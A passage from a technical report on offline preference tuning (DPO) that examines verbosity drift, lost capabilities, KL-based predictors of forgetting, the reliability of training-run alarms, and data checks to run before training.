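The model term captures overall quality, φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts, and the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty. The tanh limits the effect of very large length differences. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted win rate at equal length. For example, if φ is 0.6 and every answer is one standard deviation longer than its opponent, length alone would raise a 50% win rate to 61%, and the correction would return it to 50%.

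With this correction, the GPT-4 model's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase in correlation is less certain than the reduced sensitivity to length, since its bootstrap p-value was 0.07.

Length control could give too high a score to a model that has started to end its answers abruptly. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, the model scored 3.7% without length control and 12.2% with it, even after they added a safeguard.

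A good length-controlled score doesn't rule out verbosity. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7B model for three rounds, the last two on newly sampled responses. Without a length penalty, its answers grew to about three times the length of GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. The length-controlled win rate still rose from 29.6% after ordinary DPO to 45.5%, and the raw win rate reached 57.6%. But the Arena-Hard score fell from 22.1% to 18.1%.

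The difference between raw and length-controlled win rates can't replace measuring length directly. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), responses from DPO models based on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B had almost identical average lengths on AlpacaEval 2, but the raw rate was 2.4 points below the controlled rate for Llama and 3.5 points above it for Gemma.

Some newer judges favour longer answers, while others favour shorter ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on answers expanded with filler. Three judges, including a Llama model, favoured the longer versions, Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All of them usually preferred a long answer when the short one was incomplete. Reward models differ too. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older DeBERTa model picked the correct mathematics answer 83.7% of the time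 when that answer was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. For a newer Llama-based model, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%. A developer can test a judge by padding some good answers and checking whether its verdicts change.

### Can the dataset or an early checkpoint predict the drift?

The length gap in the dataset helps to predict the direction of drift but not its size. In Park and colleagues' dialogue data, chosen responses were 5% longer on average, yet the model's answers doubled in length. In MultiPref, annotators favoured longer responses and Markdown formatting about equally, choosing each in roughly 73% of the relevant comparisons. DPO made the 0.5B model's answers a third longer but changed its use of Markdown by less than the uncertainty between runs.

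Changing the length gap between chosen and rejected responses gives stronger evidence that it affects verbosity. *Olmo 3* reports that in a fifth of its unfiltered preference pairs, the chosen response was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one. Its developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs, which substantially shortened the trained model's answers. Scores on some mathematics benchmarks fell, but people testing the model almost always preferred the shorter answers. After later reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model performed better overall.

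DPO can leave length almost unchanged when the preference pairs are balanced for length. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) used equal numbers of rejected descriptions that were too short and too long. DPO changed the share of descriptions close to the requested length by no more than 1.2 percentage points in models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The descriptions were single sentences with explicit length instructions, so the result may not carry over to open-ended chat.

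The source of the preference labels also affects response length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on pairs in which the larger model's response was always labeled as the better one.

Early checkpoints show drift that has already begun, but there is little evidence that they predict final length. In Park and colleagues' dialogue run, answers kept getting longer after an early jump, but the run used one small model from 2023, and the newer offline results above come from finished models. An early rise can also reverse. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that answers lengthened sharply and then shortened as performance recovered, although it studied supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, not preference tuning.

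In a 470-step run, the first tenth ends at step 47, so waiting until step 100 to measure length could miss an early jump. The 256 answers sampled for a KL estimate are enough to detect a jump in length. If their lengths vary as much as those of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, which have a standard deviation of 74 tokens, the standard error of the mean is about 5 tokens, and a rise from 80 to 100 tokens would be easy to see.

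## Which signals predict lost capabilities?

The standard log contains no proven predictor of lost capabilities. The best-supported predictors are the learning rate, which the developer sets before the run, and the KL divergence from the starting model, which the developer has to measure separately. Neither shows which skill is at risk, so the developer also needs to run a small set of capability tests at each checkpoint.

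### Why chat scores can rise while skills fall

Structure, tone and length all affect a chat win rate. A mathematics score depends on the final answer, which usually requires every step to be right. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time solves 86% of five-step problems. If training lowers that rate to 94%, the model solves 73%, though the writing may look just as good. Small errors add up less on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU.

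Preference pairs can also cause such errors directly. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO-like losses may fail to make correct solutions more likely when the two responses differ by a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Likelihood displacement may also harm factual recall, since Command R models that assigned a higher likelihood to chosen responses did better on trivia questions.

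Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and the DPO loss has no term that preserves it. A model could go from 70% to 95% confidence in its answers while still getting 70% of them right, and its accuracy scores would stay the same. The benchmark tables discussed below don't measure calibration, so they can't show whether preference tuning harmed it.

### Losses in the SimPO experiments

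In 2024, Meng and colleagues applied nine offline methods to four models based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. GSM8K scores fell in 29 of the 36 combinations. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the methods with the largest chat gains also tended to lose the most:

| Method | Supervised term in the loss | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | – | 26.0% | 68.7 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 26.9% | 66.6 |
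| ORPO | yes | 28.5% | 64.6 |
| CPO | yes | 28.9% | 67.4 |
| RRHF | yes | 31.3% | 66.1 |
| KTO | no | 33.1% | 57.0 |
| IPO | no | 35.6% | 58.2 |
| DPO | no | 40.3% | 49.8 |
| R-DPO | no | 41.1% | 43.9 |
| SimPO | no | 44.7% | 50.7 |

The supervised term seems to protect mathematics but reduce chat gains. In a direct test, adding the term to a later SimPO run raised GSM8K from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered the win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. The protection isn't guaranteed, because RRHF also includes the term and lowered one Mistral model's GSM8K score from 28.1 to 4.8.

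After users complained about lost skills, Meng and colleagues repeated the SimPO training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates and tested the models without worked examples in the prompt:

| Learning rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 26.0% | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0 | 62.3 |
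| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ raised the win rate by 9 points but lowered the GSM8K score by almost 20. The lower rate had already produced two thirds of the total win-rate gain, with a GSM8K loss of only 1.5 points. A learning rate that damages one model can be harmless for another, however. At 10⁻⁶, Gemma-2-9B's win rate rose from 51.1% to 71.0% and its GSM8K score stayed at 87.4.

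### What later training reports found

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), from NVIDIA, describes the same conflict in a much larger model. During long DPO runs, gains on one metric, such as MT-Bench, usually came with losses on others, such as MMLU. The likelihood of chosen responses also fell, even when those responses were good. NVIDIA added a small supervised term to the loss and kept only pairs with high-quality chosen responses. In the final recipe, the DPO stage moved MMLU from 78.3 to 78.4, GSM8K from 87.9 to 88.5, and MT-Bench from 7.99 to 7.90. The report gives no scores for the runs that went wrong, so the size of the earlier losses is unknown.

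Two recent reports give scores before and after DPO for models that reason before answering. IFEval tests precise instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MATH contains competition problems. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from AMD, also retested the Olmo 3 checkpoints:

| Model | Tested by | IFEval | MATH | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | *Olmo 3* | 77.9 to 75.9 | 94.4 to 92.4 | 74.9 to 74.8 | 43.9 to 50.6 |
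| Olmo 3 7B Think | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 81.9 to 77.3 | 94.7 to 95.5 | 76.9 to 79.1 | 46.7 to 45.2 |
| Instella-MoE | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 81.5 to 77.1 | 94.7 to 94.9 | 80.8 to 81.7 | 40.9 to 46.8 |

Only the fall in instruction following appears in all three rows. Both models learned from the same family of preference data, which may be the cause. DPO also brought clear gains. In *Olmo 3*, it raised the score on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 67.8 to 75.1 and on PopQA, a test of factual recall, from 20.8 to 24.7.

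Published scores probably understate how often DPO causes losses, because developers choose which checkpoint to release. The Olmo 3 team compared learning rates and dataset sizes on its evaluation suite and found early stopping important. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the team preferred a final checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over those with the highest chat scores.

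Preference tuning does not always reduce capabilities, even without such selection. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on five datasets, each pairing responses from a stronger and a weaker model. GSM8K scores changed by −0.8 to +0.9 points, and IFEval scores by −0.4 to +5.8.

*GroupDPO* (2026) trained a fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B model with three losses that extend DPO to groups of eight responses. Without a supervised term, average mathematics scores fell from 38–43 at an early checkpoint to 0–3 at the end of the run. With the term, scores for one of these losses ended between 46.5 and 50.4, at most 4 points below its best checkpoint. A mathematics test partway through would have shown the decline in time to save an earlier checkpoint.

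A capability loss that appears after preference tuning may have begun earlier. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a DPO variant called Anchored Preference Optimization. Scores improved in mathematics, coding, chat and several other areas but fell on RULER, a test of long inputs. Hugging Face traced the fall mainly to an earlier stage of reasoning training. The preference examples were also limited to 24,000 tokens, so the model got no practice with longer inputs during preference tuning. Averaging the tuned weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, in a ratio of nine to one, restored the RULER score. Comparing each checkpoint with earlier stages as well as with the reference model would help locate such losses.

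### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or the online method GRPO. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and the coding test HumanEval. In a fourth experiment, they taught a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

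Across dozens of runs with different settings, the online method caused much less forgetting at the same accuracy on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts. A quadratic function of this KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

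They tested the relation more thoroughly on a small image classifier, with about 500 training runs and checkpoints per method. The network first learned to recognize clothes and digits. It then trained only on digits, where any label with the right parity (even or odd) counted as correct. Forward KL explained 96% of the variance in how much it forgot about clothes, and reverse KL explained 93%. Measures of weight change explained 34 to 58%, and changes in internal activations explained 52 to 55%.

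Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test whether staying close to the starting model reduces forgetting. Many labelings were equally correct, so they calculated the one closest to the starting model in KL. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than online reinforcement learning, which suggests that the online method's advantage came from staying close to the starting model.

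#### The comparison with SimPO

Online reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways: it trains on the model's own samples, and it pushes down wrong answers. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Samples from the current model | Fixed responses from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
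| Learns from right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | Supervised fine-tuning |

SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, and 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO. The two online methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, reached the same accuracy as the other two with lower KL divergence and less forgetting. In this experiment, the source of the samples mattered more than whether training used wrong answers.

This is the study's closest link to preference tuning, but the setting was unusual. The learning rates ran from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, 10 to 90 times the highest rate Meng and colleagues used. The preference pairs contrasted right and wrong answers on one subject, and the loss as written omits SimPO's division by response length.

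### Learning rate as a competing explanation

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. They varied whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text and kept the rest of the training fixed. The students had 1 or 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 150 steps on medical, scientific or arithmetic questions, with three random seeds per setting in the main experiments.

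At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the training text made little difference. On the arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison at the same learning rate, the opposite of the pattern in *RL's Razor*.

The extra forgetting was also avoidable, because students trained with forward KL as the loss reached similar accuracy on the new task at either learning rate. The effect of learning rate on forgetting held without gradient clipping and with KL estimated from sampled tokens. It also held on longer mathematics answers, though that check had only one run per setting.

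The two studies conflict about the source of the samples, but not necessarily about KL. A higher learning rate may cause forgetting because it moves the model further from its starting point. The distillation experiments don't settle this, because they varied the KL between the student and the teacher, not between the student and its own starting point.

### What the two studies mean for a DPO run

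Neither study trained a model with DPO on general chat preferences. *RL's Razor* includes an offline loss with rejected responses, so it gives some reason to track KL in preference tuning. However, its curve was fit to runs that changed the model much more than a typical DPO run does, and it could be less informative among runs with low KL. The distillation study isolates the effect of the learning rate better, but it has no rejected responses and can't show how lowering their probability affects other skills. The SimPO runs on Llama 3 fill part of this gap by showing that the learning rate has a strong effect in actual preference tuning, though the Gemma runs show that this effect depends on the model.

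Forward KL is easier to track than reverse KL because it doesn't require generating new text during training. Before the run, the reference model answers a fixed set of prompts. At each checkpoint, the policy scores those answers in one forward pass, and the estimate is the negative of the average log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities.

### Why the log can't replace capability tests

A model can lose skills even when the training log looks normal, as happened in Ye Yuan's Qwen3.5-4B runs. The first DPO attempt in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* converged, but the resulting model scored below the one it started from.

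The cause in that case was specific to the architecture. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Extra training rules spread tokens about evenly across the experts, and AMD had set these rules for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. When the rules were left on during DPO, the top expert changed for 54% of tokens. Turning them off reduced this share to 5%, and DPO then improved the model. Developers of mixture-of-experts models could log this share on a fixed set of texts, although the report doesn't show whether the share rises before benchmark scores fall.

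Lambert recommends running a mostly fixed set of benchmarks on many models to learn how much each score normally varies. A drop of 10 to 20 points on a usually stable test such as MMLU suggests that something in the setup is badly broken. MMLU alone is not enough, because it hardly changed when DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score. The set also needs tests in which the model writes out a solution, and tests of instruction following, factual recall and any skill missing from the preference data. The number of questions each test needs depends on how small a loss the developer wants to detect.

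### Lost ability or a changed answer format?

A benchmark score can fall even if the model can still solve the problems. The model may state its final answer in a new way that the scoring program doesn't recognize, or write so much that it reaches the token limit before giving an answer.

The measured change in a capability can depend heavily on the test setup. In the two tests of Olmo 3, which compared the same pair of checkpoints, the MATH score fell by 2.0 points in one and rose by 0.8 in the other. Lambert reports a standard deviation of only 0.25 points between repeated runs of MATH, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

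Later results from Meng and colleagues make a mismatched prompt format a less likely explanation for the GSM8K losses in Llama 3, because the mismatch would have to affect two different tests. What appears to be the same SimPO model lost 13 points with five worked examples (68.7 to 55.7) and 21 points with none (78.5 to 57.4).

Shenfeld and colleagues instead compared the original and trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. The online model scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56. This suggests that supervised training changed more than the answer format, but it doesn't show how much of any particular benchmark drop reflects lost capability.

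A developer can separate the two causes more directly with the saved answers from before and after training:

1. Count the answers that hit the token limit or contain no answer the extractor can find. If their share rises about as much as accuracy falls, the ability may be intact.
2. Score the same answers again with a more tolerant extractor, or with a judge that sees the correct answer. If strict accuracy falls from 70% to 55% but tolerant accuracy only from 72% to 70%, most of the loss is in the format. If tolerant accuracy falls to 57%, the model is solving fewer problems.
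3. Repeat the test with the model's own chat template and an explicit instruction about how to state the final answer.

Scores near zero, like those in *GroupDPO*, particularly need this check because endless repetition and a missing final answer can both produce them. IFEval, by contrast, tests whether the model follows instructions about form, so a changed format there is a real loss of capability, provided the checking program works correctly.

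## How reliable are these signals as alarms?

As of December 2026, no published study of offline preference tuning appears to have defined an alarm in advance and measured how often it catches failing runs and how often it fires on healthy ones. In the largest test from other kinds of training, alarms that fired on about one in five healthy runs caught fewer than half of the failures. An alarm that weak can justify pausing a run to read samples, but not stopping it automatically.

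### What an alarm has to show

An alarm is a signal plus a rule for acting on it, such as "pause if the mean answer length passes 300 tokens". To judge one, a developer needs to know four things:

- the detection rate, which is the share of degenerating runs in which it fires before the damage
- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy runs in which it fires at any point
- the lead time
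- whether the threshold was fixed before the run, because anyone who picks it afterwards can nearly always find a value that separates good runs from bad ones

A correlation across finished runs doesn't establish that a signal works as an alarm. The link in *ECHO* between higher accuracy and lower win rates, for example, may mostly reflect differences between losses. A correlation also has no alarm threshold, so there are no detections or false alarms to count. Values from the end of training can't show which quantity changed first.

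A full curve from a failed run shows the order of events but not the false-alarm rate. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a search agent in online training whose likelihood of giving correct responses declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while reward kept rising and gradient norms stayed stable. The run then collapsed, so the decline looks like 60 steps of warning. In DPO, however, the likelihood of the chosen responses also falls in most healthy runs, so an alarm based on that decline would go off almost every time.

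### An example with 100 runs

Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 tuning runs degenerate. An alarm catches 8 of them but also fires on 18 of the 90 healthy runs. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%, but only 8 of the 26 runs it flags (31%) are degenerating, because healthy runs are nine times as common as degenerating ones. If only 2 runs in 100 degenerated and the alarm's rates stayed the same, about 8% of the runs it flagged would be degenerating.

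The value of this alarm depends on what the developer does when it fires. Say a full run takes 20 GPU-hours, alarms come halfway through, and pausing to sample and read answers takes the equivalent of one GPU-hour. Checking all 26 flagged runs takes 26 hours, and stopping the 8 bad ones saves about 80. If the developer restarts every flagged run without checking, the 18 healthy ones lose 10 hours of training each, or 180 in total. In general, checking is worthwhile if stopping a bad run saves more than 26/8, or 3.25, times the hours a check takes.

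If an alarm fires long before a run degenerates, samples checked at that point may still look fine. In that case, it is sensible to save a checkpoint and sample more often for a while. A run can also degenerate without an alarm, as 2 of the 74 unflagged runs do.

False alarms should be counted per run, because each reading adds another chance of one. If all readings are independent, a signal with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each reading will give at least one false alarm in 15% of healthy runs when it is read 16 times per run. With three such signals, 38% of healthy runs will have at least one false alarm.

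### How well tested alarms perform

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, compared monitors on 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones from several stages of training. The failures were sudden growth in KL, reward collapse, lasting jumps in loss, and invalid numbers. Each monitor checked the log at up to four points in a run. They set its threshold using runs from other projects, allowing about one false alarm per five healthy runs, the same rate as in the example above.

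| Monitor | Failures caught | Median lead time, as a share of the planned run |
|---|---|---|
| Spike in the loss | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5, reading the log and settings | 29% | 8% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the log and settings | 36% | 9% |
| Boosted trees (a statistical classifier) on curve statistics | 41% | 60% |

A KL threshold caught 51% of the failures, but Zhao and colleagues left it out of the comparison because a KL criterion was used to define 38 of the 100 failures. That overlap would inflate the threshold's detection rate.

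If one run in ten fails, about 18% of the boosted trees' alarms would be correct. Letting the trees stop runs automatically would lose more useful training than it saved. They saved an average of 20% of the planned training per failed run but cut off 17% per healthy run. Over 10 failed and 90 healthy runs, that saves 2 runs' worth of compute and loses about 15 runs' worth of useful training. The trees' lead time is probably long because they detect the kinds of run that tend to fail, not the start of a particular failure.

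In a separate test, the monitors saw only a short window of the log. When the window ended 2% of the planned run length before the failure (about 9 steps in a 470-step DPO run), both language models in the table ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. When it ended 10% before the failure (about 47 steps), Claude Opus 5 did so 61% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 67%.

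These results combine the training stages, so they give no separate figure for preference tuning. All the failures also appeared in the logged metrics, whereas verbosity and lost skills can be entirely absent from a DPO log.

An alarm can have few false positives and still rarely fire early. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor that estimates how often a model gives misaligned answers and fires when the estimate reaches 6%. Its false-positive rate across checkpoints was 2%. But in the 24 runs where both the estimate and the measured rate reached 6%, the alarm fired before the measured rate got there in 4, at the same time in 16 and afterward in 4. A developer could use a monitor like this to decide when to stop a run, but would usually not have time to prevent the damage.

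### Lead-time claims from online reinforcement learning

Explicit claims about lead time come from online training, where fresh responses and their rewards are available at every step.

#### Thresholds from one practitioner's runs

The warning of 30 to 100 steps comes from Verma's (2026) guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma calls entropy the most predictive metric and treats a fall from about 0.4 towards 0.05 as a sign of coming collapse. He suggests an alarm when entropy stays below 0.10 for about 10 consecutive steps, alongside a maximum KL of about 0.5. The guide describes these values as "starting points, not universals", and the chapter that gives them doesn't report how many healthy runs cross the same thresholds.

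An alarm that waits for entropy to stay below 0.10 for 10 consecutive steps can fire too late to give warning. In one of the guide's runs, which trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. If the fall was steady, entropy passed 0.10 near step 25, so the alarm would have fired near step 34, after entropy had reached 0.03.

#### Polarized scores before a collapse

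Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to research and answer questions. In each round the model wrote its own scoring rubrics, then trained on the resulting scores. They deliberately continued past the point where they would normally stop and tracked polarization, the share of scores at 0 or at least 0.99:

| Round | Polarization | Training reward | Final KL | Lowest entropy | Average score on research tasks |
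|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.24 | 0.310 | 0.23 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.38 | 0.094 | 0.69 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.62 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.66 | 0.066 | 0.87 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.767 | 0.19 | 0.055 | 0.69 | none (training collapsed) |

Polarization more than tripled in round 3, one round before the scores collapsed. Final KL kept falling because each round started from the previous round's model and measured KL against it, which hid the total drift. Reward rose through round 4, so both of the usual metrics looked healthy while the model was failing.

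The proposed rule is to stop when polarization exceeds 0.15 or twice the previous round's value, whichever is larger. Mei and colleagues checked it only against finished runs, and it is unreliable even there. In the smaller model, the alarm gave no lead time because it fired in round 3, the same round in which the average score fell from 51.2 to 49.2. Anyone who ignored it would have received no alarm in round 4, because round 3's polarization of 0.195 raised the threshold to 0.39. In the 14-billion-parameter model, polarization rose by a factor of 2.4, from 0.026 to about 0.06. They report that the rule fired, but 0.06 is well below the 0.15 minimum.

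#### A rule tried on held-out runs

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) used a better design, testing a warning rule on runs that had not been used to develop it. The runs trained agents online with an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The rule caught all three collapses in the held-out runs, 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. The run that triggered it scored below its baseline in a later evaluation, so that alarm may have been partly right.

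The counts are too small to establish the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. Three catches out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and one false alarm in 11 with a true false-alarm rate as high as 41% (both from 95% confidence intervals). The results also may not apply to DPO, because the collapses came from the way GRPO rescales rewards within a group of responses, which DPO doesn't do.

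### Why thresholds transfer badly

Entropy thresholds borrowed from other work would have been poor alarms in the rubric runs. Verma's floor of 0.10 would never have fired, even in the rounds that failed. Mei and colleagues suggest a secondary warning when entropy drops below 0.70, but that would have fired in each of the first three rounds and not in round 4, when the scores collapsed. The drop needed to reach a fixed floor also depends on the model's normal entropy. Reaching 0.10 takes a 75% drop in a model whose entropy is usually 0.4, and a 90% drop in one whose entropy is usually 1.0.

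In offline training, several settings change what a number means:

- **Beta and the loss.** Rewards and margins scale with beta, so a threshold set at one beta is wrong at another. SimPO's rewards need thresholds of their own.
- **Response length.** A KL of 20 nats is 0.2 per token in a 100-token answer and 0.02 in a 1,000-token one.
- **Model size.** von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, advises investigating any change of more than 30% in mean length from the starting model. On the MultiPref data, DPO lengthened Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers by 33% and Llama-3.1-8B's by 22%, so the rule would flag only the smaller model.
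- **Starting checkpoint.** In *ECHO*, SimPO with triple training collapsed from a base model but not from a fine-tuned one.

von Csefalvay's example code also sets a KL warning at 0.5, the same value as Verma's. All four runs in Song and colleagues' comparison of DPO and HyPO would have crossed it, including the best one. Their KL was at least 27 nats on answers of at most 53 tokens, which is above 0.5 even per token. A KL alarm copied from online training can also fail silently, because a standard DPO log has no KL for it to read.

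### Setting a threshold from earlier runs

The simplest alternative to a threshold borrowed from another setup is the range seen in healthy runs of the same recipe, with the same starting model, loss, beta and kind of data. Suppose the alarm fires when a signal goes higher than it did at any point in n earlier healthy runs. If the next healthy run is like the others, the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). Five earlier runs therefore give a false-alarm rate of about 17%, and getting it down to 5% takes 19 runs. Few teams repeat a recipe that often, but even three or four runs show which movements are normal.

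Indirect evidence supports comparing a run with related runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in forecasting loss curves fell by 39% when Zhao and colleagues gave it the complete curves of three related runs. They did not test whether this also helps detect failures.

#### Changes in slope

A signal's slope depends less than its level on where the run started. To estimate the slope, von Csefalvay fits a straight line through recent readings. Using more readings makes the estimate more precise but delays the alarm. If each KL reading has a standard error of 1.25 nats, the difference between two successive readings has a standard error of about 1.8 nats. A line through five readings reduces the error in the slope to 0.4 nats per interval, but with a reading every 45 steps, those five span 180 steps, a quarter of a 720-step run. Slopes also depend on the learning rate and beta, so they still need to be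 compared with those of healthy runs.

von Csefalvay writes that changes in response length often come hundreds of steps before more obvious failures, but gives no data for this. Many offline runs last only a few hundred steps in total.

#### Two signals together

Requiring two signals to fire before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more degenerating runs. In the 100-run example, suppose a second signal has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's. Both would fire on 64% of degenerating runs and 4% of healthy ones, giving about 6 correct alarms and 4 false ones. Almost two thirds of the alarms would then be correct, up from 31%.

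Signals from the same log rarely err independently. The chosen log-probability, the margin and entropy can all change just because the policy is moving away from the reference model. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a language model's judgement to the curve statistics barely improved detection, probably because both relied on much the same log data. A better pair is a logged metric and a measurement on fresh samples, such as a downturn in top-10 entropy and a falling win rate.

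Verma uses a joint rule of this kind during training, because low entropy can also accompany useful learning. Low entropy alone triggers a warning and saves a checkpoint. The run stops only if the spread of rewards is also low and the held-out score has stopped improving.

### Testing an alarm on offline runs

*Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026) tested a detector in supervised fine-tuning that compares the loss on 64 clean examples with the training loss every ten steps. It caught severely corrupted data during the run, but subtler failures showed up only in a held-out evaluation. The study also planned a preference-tuning test with DPO but dropped it because the control run that was supposed to succeed didn't improve the model by the required margin.

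*ECHO* correctly forecast one collapse in advance, but a single run provides no false-alarm rate.

A developer who trains the same recipe regularly can collect the missing evidence on an alarm's reliability by fixing a threshold and recording when the alarm would have fired, without acting on it. If the developer stopped the run at that point, nobody would learn whether it would have recovered. Checking text samples taken at regular intervals shows when the damage began, independently of the signal. This takes many runs, because even if an alarm catches 8 of 10 degenerating runs, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

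## Which automated checks should run before release?

The most important check before release is to compare the tuned model with its starting model on the same prompts, using the decoding settings users will get. Checks on the data and during the run can catch some faults before they waste a training run, but they can't replace that comparison. There is evidence for individual checks, but not for a complete pipeline.

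The tables below label the kind of support for each check. "Experiment" means a comparison of models or training runs showed the fault or the benefit of fixing it. "Practice" means a developer reports using the check or finding the fault. "Reasoning" means the check follows from how training or statistics work.

### Before training: the preference pairs

Checking the data takes little compute compared with a wasted run. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that DPO took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs (80 GPU-hours) for its 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs (about 1,200 GPU-hours) for its 70-billion-parameter model.

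| Check | Failure it catches | Cost | Action on failure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 200 random pairs | Reversed or careless labels | A few hours of reading | Relabel or drop the source | Reasoning |
| Print examples as the model will see them | Missing instructions, wrong chat template | Minutes | Fix the code and rebuild the data | Practice |
| Count truncated responses | Answers without an ending | Minutes | Raise the limit or drop the pair | Reasoning |
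| Count repeated prompts | Extra training for little gain | Minutes | Add new prompts instead | Experiment |
| Search for benchmark questions | Inflated test scores | Minutes to hours | Remove the matches | Practice |
| Search for other models' names | A model that misstates its identity | Minutes | Filter the chosen responses | Practice |
| Compare chosen and rejected lengths | Verbosity drift | Minutes | Cap or balance the difference | Experiment |
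| Score both responses with a reward model | Poor chosen responses, or too little contrast | One scoring pass | Generate better responses | Experiment |
| Compute a pair-risk score such as CHES | Likelihood displacement | One forward pass | Inspect the riskiest pairs | Experiment, on few models |

#### Labels, templates and truncation

If 20 of 200 pairs look wrong to a careful reader, the error rate in the whole dataset is probably between 7% and 15%. The choice of judge may matter less than these errors. In the Tülu 3 experiments, five language models labeled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the average scores of the resulting DPO models ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.

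A formatting bug can leave benchmark scores unchanged. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a bug that deleted the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model) from every example in a supervised fine-tuning dataset. The benchmark scores looked fine, and fixing the bug didn't change them. The team noticed it only because the model ignored instructions to act like a pirate.

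Preference data can have the same fault. According to Hugging Face's documentation, TRL automatically applies the chat template to data in its conversational format. The template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers who supply plain text need to check that it already contains the right markers.

Truncation can teach a model not to stop. If a length limit, such as the 2,048 tokens Tülu 3 used, cuts off a long chosen response but not the shorter rejected one, only the rejected response has an end-of-text token. DPO then lowers that token's probability without raising it after the chosen response.

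#### Duplicates, overlap and identity

Repeating prompts with different response pairs adds training time with little benefit. Tülu 3 expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining the four responses to each prompt. Average performance stayed about the same, with slight drops on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and a reading test. Adding new prompts did improve the model.

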